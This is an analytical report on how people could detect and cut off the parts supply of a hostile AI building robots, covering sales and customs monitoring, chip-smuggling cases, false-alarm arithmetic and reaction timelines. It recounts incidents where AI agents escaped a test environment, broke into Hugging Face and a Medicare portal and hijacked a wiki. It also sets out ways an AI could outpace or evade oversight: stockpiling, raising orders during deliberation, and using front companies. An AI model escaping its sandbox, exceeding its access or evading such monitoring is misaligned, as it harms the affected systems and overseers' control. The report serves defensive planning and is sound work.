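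The analogy with nuclear material fails in several ways. Physics sets a rough minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, but nobody knows how many robots a hostile AI would need. If it needed only 1,000 robots, a monitor looking for 60,000 reducers would react too late.

Plutonium also has few lawful owners, and most safeguards agreements require countries to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. A robot maker can buy as many gears as it can afford without telling anybody, and makers of factory arms buy the same types. Inspectors can find microscopic traces of past nuclear work by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth, but stored gearboxes leave no such traces in a warehouse.

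Robot parts are easier to monitor in one respect, because a reserve needs so many different ones. An AI with every part except reducers couldn't build ordinary humanoids, so a monitor might learn enough by watching two or three parts that are hard to replace. Nuclear inspectors similarly don't apply full safeguards to uranium ore, but wait until the material is pure enough to make into fuel or enrich. A monitor could likewise ignore steel and start with finished gears.

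### Sales records and customs data

A gear maker that knew roughly how many robots each customer made could spot one that was ordering more reducers than it needed. But each seller sees only its own sales, so finding a customer that bought a little too much from each would require combining the records of all the main sellers. Competing firms are usually reluctant to share such records, though they might give them to a government that promised to keep them secret.

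Sales records can reveal a sudden rush of purchases. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with illegally sending servers with Nvidia's AI chips to China. About a fifth of the shipments by value were made within a few weeks in 2025, just before new licensing rules were due to take effect, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. A monthly chart of sales to that customer would have shown a large spike. The charges came about ten months after that rush, though investigators may have noticed the spike much earlier.

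Customs data cover many sellers but are much less detailed. The international six-digit code for robot gearboxes also covers ball screws and torque converters, so a rise in imports under that code could come from a car factory. Customs data also omit parts that a factory buys within its own country. Trade figures gave outsiders only a vague idea of Huawei's chip reserve.

The IAEA matches each reported shipment of nuclear material with a receipt and tells governments twice a year which ones don't match. A similar system for reducers would compare what gear makers say they sent with what robot makers say they received. It would quickly reveal a delivery that never arrived, but not a reserve whose owner reported every delivery honestly. To find that reserve, the monitor would have to compare what the owner received with what it produced.

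### What the chip diversion cases show

Governments have watched sales of advanced AI chips more closely than those of almost any other electronic part, so these sales are the best available test of how well checks on buyers work. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, and sellers are supposed to find out who will use them and where.

The indictment in the Super Micro case says two of the accused directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence to China* (2026). That is about a fifth of the order, so the $510 million may well cover the same rush of shipments as Business Standard's figure. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, says the men broke its rules.

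The seller, Super Micro, did check on its customer, and in August 2025 its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors had been shown non-working copies and that the real servers were already in China (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). They also claim that the accused deceived the auditors, one of whom was being entertained at the buyer's expense when he should have been doing an inspection (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, 2026).

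Testing a few servers chosen at random would probably have settled the matter. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to test. If there are *N* items, at least *D* of them are false, and the inspector accepts a chance *β* of missing them all, then the number to test is

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)).

If a tenth of 2,107 servers were false, an inspector who tested 23 would have a 90% chance of finding a false one. If only one in a hundred were false, the inspector would have to test 219 for the same chance. These figures assume that the inspector picks the servers and that the test never mistakes a false one for a real one.

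Other cases suggest that simple questions can also help. In Tampa, prosecutors say the buyer of AI chips bound for China was a property firm, Janford Realtor, that had never completed a property deal. Anyone who asked why it needed the chips might have become suspicious. In a Los Angeles case, shipments had paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore that appeared valid, and exports to those countries didn't need a licence then, so customs officers who checked only the forms would have had no reason to stop the shipments.

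EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, with some guilty pleas and judgments so far. In the Super Micro case, one defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in a separate indictment, which alleges that 74 of 130 servers reached China.

Similar cases keep appearing. The US Justice Department announced one, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) says it raised questions about the role of major companies and the officials who enforce the controls. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million.

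Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because the number of shipments officials missed is unknown. But the sums are worrying, because parts for 100,000 robots would cost about $2 billion by the earlier estimate, less than the orders in the Super Micro case. If the allegations are true, one buyer placed orders of that size for some of the world's most closely watched goods, and the seller's own audits didn't stop them. Sellers also have a reason not to investigate such a large customer too closely.

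### Owners, buildings and electricity

Ownership records could help a monitor see when apparently separate buyers share an owner. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes chip exporters, foreign chip plants and data centres investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets companies with links to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among these countries.

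The rule is too new to have a track record. It also depends partly on how well governments know who owns what, which varies by country. Britain has had a public register of companies' controlling owners since 2016, whereas the US Treasury decided in March 2025 that companies formed in the United States no longer had to report theirs. Even a perfect register would list only people and companies, so if an AI influenced ten firms solely through its advice, their ownership records would show no connection.

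A reserve of parts would be hard to detect by looking at buildings, since even parts for 100,000 humanoid robots would fit in an ordinary distribution warehouse. A large store of batteries might be easier to find, because many local fire authorities require a permit to keep one.

Inspectors could look for unused or missing chips by comparing a data centre's chip imports with its electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips working flat out need about 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If a data centre imported that many and drew only 5 megawatts, at least some of the chips would be idle, lightly used or somewhere else, and an inspector could visit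 to find out which.

Power records could reveal a factory that was making more robots than it reported, but not a reserve of gears, because stored parts use no electricity.

### Logs of what AI agents buy

If an AI agent does the buying, its owners can record every order and compare it with what the factory needs. The amount to order is

planned use + agreed safety stock − stock on hand − parts already on order.

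Suppose the invented factory plans to use 60,000 sensors next month and its managers want 14,000 left at the end. It has 20,000 in the warehouse and 28,000 on the way, so it needs to order 26,000. If the agent ordered 40,000, a simple program could flag the extra 14,000 and ask a manager to approve them.

Comparing orders with the production plan and safety stock may be the cheapest check, and it could flag an excess before the seller ships anything. It works only if people set the plan and the safety stock, because an AI agent that set them itself could make any order look necessary. There is hardly any evidence of how well the check would work, because small shops like the one Andon Labs opened are a poor test for a factory with thousands of parts.

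### Five hundred false alarms

All of these checks will sometimes flag honest buyers. Suppose 10,000 companies buy robot parts and one of them is building a reserve for a hostile AI. Suppose also that a test based on order sizes flags a real case 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of honest companies. It will flag about 500 honest companies, so even if it also flags the real one, an investigator who picks a flagged company at random has only about a 1 in 500 chance of finding it.

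A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm rate at about 1%, to limit how many discrepancies its staff have to investigate. At that rate, the test would still produce about 100 false alarms among the 10,000 buyers, and it would probably miss more real cases than a looser test.

Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms to catch more diversions, much as air travellers have accepted stricter security since the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is reasonable for the few plants that handle plutonium, but harder to apply to 10,000 ordinary companies. If each investigation took one person two weeks, 500 investigations would take about 20 person-years, and a new batch could arrive every month.

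Companies that hoard parts as a precaution cause more false alarms. Since the Nexperia dispute, many companies have had good reason to hold more chips. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 companies are adding to their stocks, and the order test flags 40% of those. False alarms would then rise from 500 to about 1,550. Order sizes would therefore be least reliable during a shortage, when an AI might also want to stockpile.

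Combining tests helps a great deal if their errors are independent, so that an honest company flagged by one test is no more likely than other honest companies to be flagged by the next. The table assumes that each test catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of honest companies, and that investigators look only at companies flagged by every test.

| Number of tests | False alarms | Chance of catching the real case | Chance that a flagged company is the real case |
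|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | 3% |
| 3 | About 1 | 73% | 37% |

The price is a greater chance of missing the real case, which rises from 10% with one test to 27% with three.

Many obvious tests aren't independent, though. A company that orders extra chips because it fears a shortage will also rent more warehouse space and borrow more money. If a warehouse test flags 60% of hoarding companies, whether or not the order test has flagged them, the two tests together would produce about 740 false alarms rather than 25.

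The monitor needs signs that a cautious company wouldn't show. A company worried about a chip shortage would stockpile chips, whereas building a reserve of robots requires every part in the right proportions, such as six planetary reducers for every four cycloidal ones. A company planning to expand would also buy matching sets, but it would order machine tools too, and after some months it should be making more robots. If the extra parts kept arriving and the robots never appeared, neither fear of a shortage nor planned growth would explain the purchases. The monitor could then send someone to count the stock.

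### Which stockpiles would be easiest to see

The table rates how easily a monitor could notice somebody storing enough of each part for 10,000 humanoids. The ratings are rough judgements based on how many firms sell the part and how many other buyers it has.

| Input | Who would see the orders | Other buyers | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | A few specialised makers | Makers of factory arms | High |
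| Advanced AI processors | The chip designer, server makers and export officials | Data centres, in very large numbers | High across borders, lower at home |
| Neodymium magnets | Chinese licensing officials, if exported | Makers of cars and wind turbines | Medium |
| Position sensors | Specialised makers | Makers of many kinds of machine | Medium |
| Servo motors | Many makers | Most of manufacturing | Low |
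| Microcontrollers and transistors | Distributors | Nearly all electronics firms | Very low |
| Battery cells | Cell makers and distributors | Carmakers, in far larger amounts | Very low |

The market shares in the earlier example of 100,000 humanoids point the same way, with reducers at the top and batteries at the bottom.

A monitor with a small staff should therefore probably track reducers first. If it did this well, missing a hoard of transistors would matter little, because the AI couldn't build many ordinary humanoids without reducers. Tracking reducers would no longer be enough if the AI could make its own or design a robot that didn't need precise ones. The monitor would then also have to watch purchases of gear-cutting machines.

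Drones are harder to monitor because most have no reducers. Their motors, chips and batteries are all near the bottom of the table, so a monitor would have to rely more on factory records and the agents' purchase logs.

### Identifying AI agents as buyers

A seller may not know whether a person or an AI placed an order. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that markets depend on knowing who the parties to a contract are, and that there is no system yet for identifying and registering AI agents. It suggests that any agent that makes a contract could have to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be legally responsible for everything it did.

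*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews several versions of this idea. The legal scholar Noam Kolt surveys proposals for labels that show when an AI agent is involved, registration like that of businesses, and real-time logs of what agents do. Kevin Werbach, another legal scholar, proposes tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique number. The next also records its purpose, who is responsible for it, what data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, companies that register their agents get some legal protection.

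*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents to have a valid registration before doing anything of economic significance. Businesses would have to check the registration, as banks check their customers' identity, and a business that failed to do so could share liability for what the agent did. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks. Sellers would not normally learn who was behind an agent, but investigators could find out.

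*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes software that could do part of this. It verifies that the user is a real legal person without revealing their identity, then links the agent to that user in a shared digital record. The agent's identifier includes a fingerprint of its code, which could show whether somebody has changed the code.

Current law falls well short of these proposals. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no US federal law on AI identity, although NIST, the government's standards agency, published a concept paper on the subject in February 2026. Singapore's cybersecurity agency issued guidance in October 2025 calling on organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents. The European Union requires registration only for certain high-risk AI systems.

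Identification would help most if the same number appeared on all of an agent's orders, whichever seller received them. An authority could then add up the orders and find a total that no single seller could see. It might also notice that one AI model was advising ten firms to store the same part, but only if the register recorded the model behind each agent as well as its owner. Fewer of the proposals cover recording the model.

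A register of agents would contain little information about orders that people place on an AI's advice. To detect those orders, the authority would need reports of all purchases above a certain size, whoever made them.

### Who would have to report

Export rules already require sellers to report some chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that American-owned buyers in the five higher-risk countries don't need a licence under the new chip rule, but whoever ships the chips to them must report it.

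The makers of precision reducers could report in the same way. There are few of them, they deal directly with large customers, and listing sales above some threshold every month or year would take them little work. Robot makers above a certain size could declare their stocks of a few important parts, and inspectors would occasionally count them. The companies that run purchasing agents would keep the order logs and hand them over if the other figures were inconsistent.

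Comparing these records would expose errors in any one of them. If a gear maker left out a sale, the robot maker's declared delivery would reveal it, and the order log would show who had asked for the gears. The scheme would have to include China, Japan and the other countries where the gears come from. The American rule covers advanced chips but not gears, motors or sensors.

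## How long people take to notice, decide and enforce a cut

Sales reports from gear makers would help only if somebody read them and acted in time. People first have to notice that something is wrong. They then have to agree on a cut and get suppliers to obey it, and after that the factory keeps running on its stock. Counting from the first sign of a hostile move, a cut works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce + time to survive < time the AI needs to reach its aim.

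The reaction window is therefore the time the AI needs minus its time to survive.

Suppose the AI that runs the invented factory wants another 50,000 robots, which would take 500 days at 100 a day. If the factory has a 30-day reserve of every part, people have 470 days to stop deliveries before the AI can reach that total. If it has a year's reserve, they have 135 days. An AI that wanted only 30,000 robots could build them all from a year's reserve, even if people stopped deliveries on the first day.

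Growth shortens the window. If the factory doubled its output every year and started with the same number of parts, the 470 days would shrink to 336 and the 135 days to 120.

### Noticing

The best-dated evidence of how long people take to notice what AI agents are doing comes from two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents. Both were computer intrusions, not purchases of parts, and the agents seem to have been trying only to complete tasks OpenAI had set them.

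In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the main break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected it that week and went public on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but didn't know which model they ran on, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. (Hugging Face puts the start of the attack at 9 July, Fortune (2026) reports, which would make it eleven.)

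OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test but said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline, but the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI took 23 days from the June alarm to discover what its agents were doing. A manager could just as easily dismiss an alarm about surplus gears.

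The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
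- 10 September: OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: The agency's staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline that evening.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office hears about the incident.

OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to notice and another four to tell anyone outside the company. It said it spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

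In a third case, agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), a technology reporter at Fortune, writes that OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters reported it, and that some employees said they had known for weeks. While only the AI's developer knows about a problem, the time left to react shrinks, unless the developer is willing and able to stop the AI itself.

Australia plans to require companies to report such incidents within a fixed time but hasn't yet said how long, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no existing Australian law, so officials had little legal basis for punishing the company.

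A stockpile would probably take longer to notice than either break-in. Hugging Face had good reason to investigate because it had been attacked, but a gear maker would have reason to welcome a large new customer. Huawei's purchases from TSMC are a closer comparison. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies, or unpackaged chips, for its AI processors (TrendForce, 2025, *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC*). It already had the chips when the purchases came to public attention in October 2024, after the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found a TSMC chip inside (Bicheno, 2024, *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*).

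### Deciding

Governments can decide quickly when the evidence is clear. The United States ordered TSMC to stop all shipments of advanced chips to China less than three weeks after the press reported the TechInsights discovery, according to *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024). Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by the end of that month the United States had banned sales to Russia of chips made with American equipment or designs. TSMC stopped supplying its Russian customers almost immediately, although Taiwan did not impose its own limits until June, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank.

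The US Department of Commerce took about two years to decide to blacklist Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether the company was diverting AI chips to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it has complied with the law.

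Investigators may have wanted to protect a criminal case. Trade policy may also have played a part. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had blacklisted nobody since October 2025 and had held off on several Chinese technology firms. It blacklisted Megaspeed about two weeks after the company became headline news.

Nvidia stopped selling about 17 months before the government acted, so a supplier that becomes suspicious can start a cut on its own. But the AI could then buy from other sellers, who might not know about the suspicion.

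A robot maker with a year's supply of gears would look more like Megaspeed than an invading army. Its owners would have lawyers and a plausible business plan, and officials would have to argue about what the gears were for.

### The harm to people

Officials would also hesitate because hospitals, farms and power grids depend on the same supply chains. Microcontrollers similar to those in a robot's joints are used in infusion pumps, tractors and the relays that protect power lines from faults. If governments closed the plants that make these chips, robot production would eventually stop, but hospitals would struggle to replace broken pumps and farmers might miss a harvest because they lacked a part. China restricted magnet exports to retaliate against the United States, but the controls also affected Suzuki in Japan.

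How much a general ban hurts other people depends partly on the AI factory's share of world demand for the banned input. The invented factory takes about 7% of the world's planetary reducers, so a worldwide ban on their sale would deprive other buyers of about 13 reducers for every one it kept from the AI. For batteries the ratio is about 27,000 to one. Hospitals and farms also need far fewer precision reducers than batteries, which is another reason to start with reducers.

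A broad cut is harder to sustain if the AI has a large reserve. Everyone starts using up stock on the same day, and most firms have enough for only days or weeks. If the AI has 30 days of supplies, people have to put up with a month of shortages before its factory stops. If it has enough for a year, hospitals and food producers could run out many months before it does, and governments might well give up because the public would see a lot of harm without any sign that the cut was working.

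In principle, officials should order a cut if

*p* × *L* > *H*,

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *L* is the loss a cut would prevent, and *H* is the harm it would cause. If the harm is a twentieth of the loss, a cut is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 5%. But few governments would close factories on a 5% suspicion. The harm would be immediate and they would get the blame, while the loss would still be a matter of opinion. They would probably wait for better evidence, and the AI would keep receiving parts in the meantime.

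Governments can avoid much of the harm by banning sales to a particular buyer and leaving everyone else free to trade, as the American blacklist does. The list has to cover companies that might buy on the AI's behalf. The Megaspeed order, for example, named six affiliates in three countries. Exempting hospitals from a general ban causes a similar problem, because a front company could claim to be buying for a hospital.

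### One input or many

Banning a single specialised input is quicker than banning many and harms fewer people, but it works only if the AI can't get that input elsewhere or do without it. Russia, for example, found some goods harder to replace than others. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) compares how well it replaced 50 types of goods that Western governments listed as most important to its weapons industry. Russia had lasting difficulty replacing integrated circuits, the most sensitive group. It found new sellers of bearings and optical parts in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its imports of both have probably fallen little.

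A ban can also be too narrow. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Russia uses many ordinary chips of the kind found in consumer products, which export controls rarely cover. If the controls had covered only the most advanced chips, Russian weapons factories would have lost much less. Robots also need many ordinary chips, and a ban on those chips would affect nearly every electronics firm.

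Cutting several inputs at once protects against misjudging which one the AI lacks. It also requires more governments to agree, because the suppliers are in different countries and no single authority can order them all to stop. The group that imposed controls on Russia consists of the European Union and 11 other governments, and doesn't include China.

To cut off an input completely, every country that makes it has to act, so the slowest one sets the date. But people need to cut off only one essential input. If country *c* stops deliveries of input *i* on day *R*ᵢ꜀, and the factory has *s*ᵢ days of cover for that input, output stops on

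the smallest value of (the latest *R*ᵢ꜀ + *s*ᵢ) among the inputs the factory cannot do without.

Suppose three countries make position sensors, and the slowest takes 200 days to join the cut. The factory has a 21-day stock of sensors, so it would run out on day 221. If all the factory's motors come from one country, which acts on day 60, its 45-day stock of motors would run out on day 105. Withholding motors would stop the factory sooner, even though its stock of motors lasts longer, because only one government has to agree.

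The government of the country where the factory is located may be able to act fastest. It can stop lorries at the gate, wherever the parts come from, without disrupting deliveries to anyone else. This doesn't help if that government needs the factory, or if the AI has influence over it, as in *AI 2027*.

### What gets through

Imports of the listed goods fell quickly after the 2022 controls, to well under half their earlier level, according to Risinger and colleagues. By late 2022 imports were recovering because China was selling more. The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (2022) cites customs records showing that at least $2.6 billion worth of computer components and electronics still reached Russia between April and October. American companies' products accounted for at least $777 million of that, although Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments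 said they hadn't shipped anything. One Estonian company sent $17 million worth, mostly under contracts signed before the war, according to OSINT for Ukraine's *Where does Russia get its Microchips?*.

Russia also seems to have stocked up beforehand. In December 2021 it imported $63 million worth of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands, compared with about $20 million in a typical month that year. The extra equaled about two normal months of Dutch supplies.

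Estimates of how much trade eventually recovered differ widely. Risinger and colleagues find that total imports of the listed goods stayed more than 50% below their earlier value for an extended period. But the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), where they work, had earlier put the fall in 2023 at only about 10%. The earlier estimate used Russian customs records. Those records are no longer complete, so the new estimate uses the exports other countries report, which the researchers acknowledge misses some trade. KSE (2023) also found that imports of some Western companies' products through third countries had fully recovered in value. Values may overstate the recovery, because sellers charge Russia more than they used to.

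The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia AI hardware with a total power rating of more than 1.5 gigawatts has also leaked into China. That could be 1.5 million chips or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, though SemiAnalysis hasn't published an exact number. Companies often leave inspections to local sales staff, which is one weakness in the controls, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

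Governments can close some leaks quickly. Russia's imports of electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras from India rose from a monthly average of at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July an American official had reportedly warned Indian banks that they could face sanctions for handling such trade, and by September the imports had fallen to $7 million. The threat worked because Indian banks need access to the American financial system. The threat of sanctions has had much less effect on China, which supplies about three quarters of Russia's imports of the listed goods.

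Some orders allow deliveries to continue for a time. Megaspeed's listing took effect at once, but shipments in transit got 30 days to arrive, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Under the same terms, the invented factory could have received all 14 days of sensors in its pipeline.

### The two cases with realistic delays

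These incidents suggest rough delays for the invented factory. In a quick reaction, people might take 10 days to notice (as with Hugging Face), 20 to decide (as with the order to TSMC) and 10 to enforce the cut. The last figure seems optimistic, since OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down all the related models on its own computers. In a mixed reaction, people take 85 days to notice (as with the Medicare breach), 20 to decide and 60 to close the main leaks. A slow reaction is the same except that the decision takes 700 days, roughly as long as with Megaspeed.

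The AI needs 500 days to build its 50,000 robots, so the cut succeeds only if output stops before day 500.

| Reaction | Deliveries stop on day | Output stops with 30 days of cover | Output stops with a year's reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 | Day 70 | Day 405 |
| Mixed | 165 | Day 195 | Day 530 |
| Slow | 845 | Day 875 | Day 1,210 |

If the factory holds 30 days of stock, the outcome depends mostly on how long people take to decide. The quick and mixed reactions both succeed with hundreds of days to spare, and only a delay like Megaspeed's lets the AI win. Removing the factory's entire stock would gain people only 30 days.

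When the reserve would last a year, its size matters most. The mixed reaction fails by 30 days, so noticing a month or two earlier would make it succeed. But halving the reserve in advance would gain 182 days, more than people could save by reacting instantly.

The AI could also move from the first case towards the second while people were still deliberating. If it doubled its orders on day 0 and suppliers could fill them, the factory would gain a day of cover every day. Under the mixed reaction, it would have 195 days of cover when deliveries stopped, and output would continue until day 360 instead of day 195. Officials could prevent this by limiting deliveries to normal use early on, while they were still arguing about a full cut. The limit would do little harm to anybody else.

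All the figures in the table assume that no supplies arrive after the cut. If half the normal supply still arrived, a year's reserve would last two years at full output, and the AI would have its 50,000 robots on day 500 even if people reacted quickly. With a 30-day reserve, the factory would run at full speed until day 100 and at half speed after that. It would finish the last robot on day 900, so the cut would only delay the AI by 400 days.
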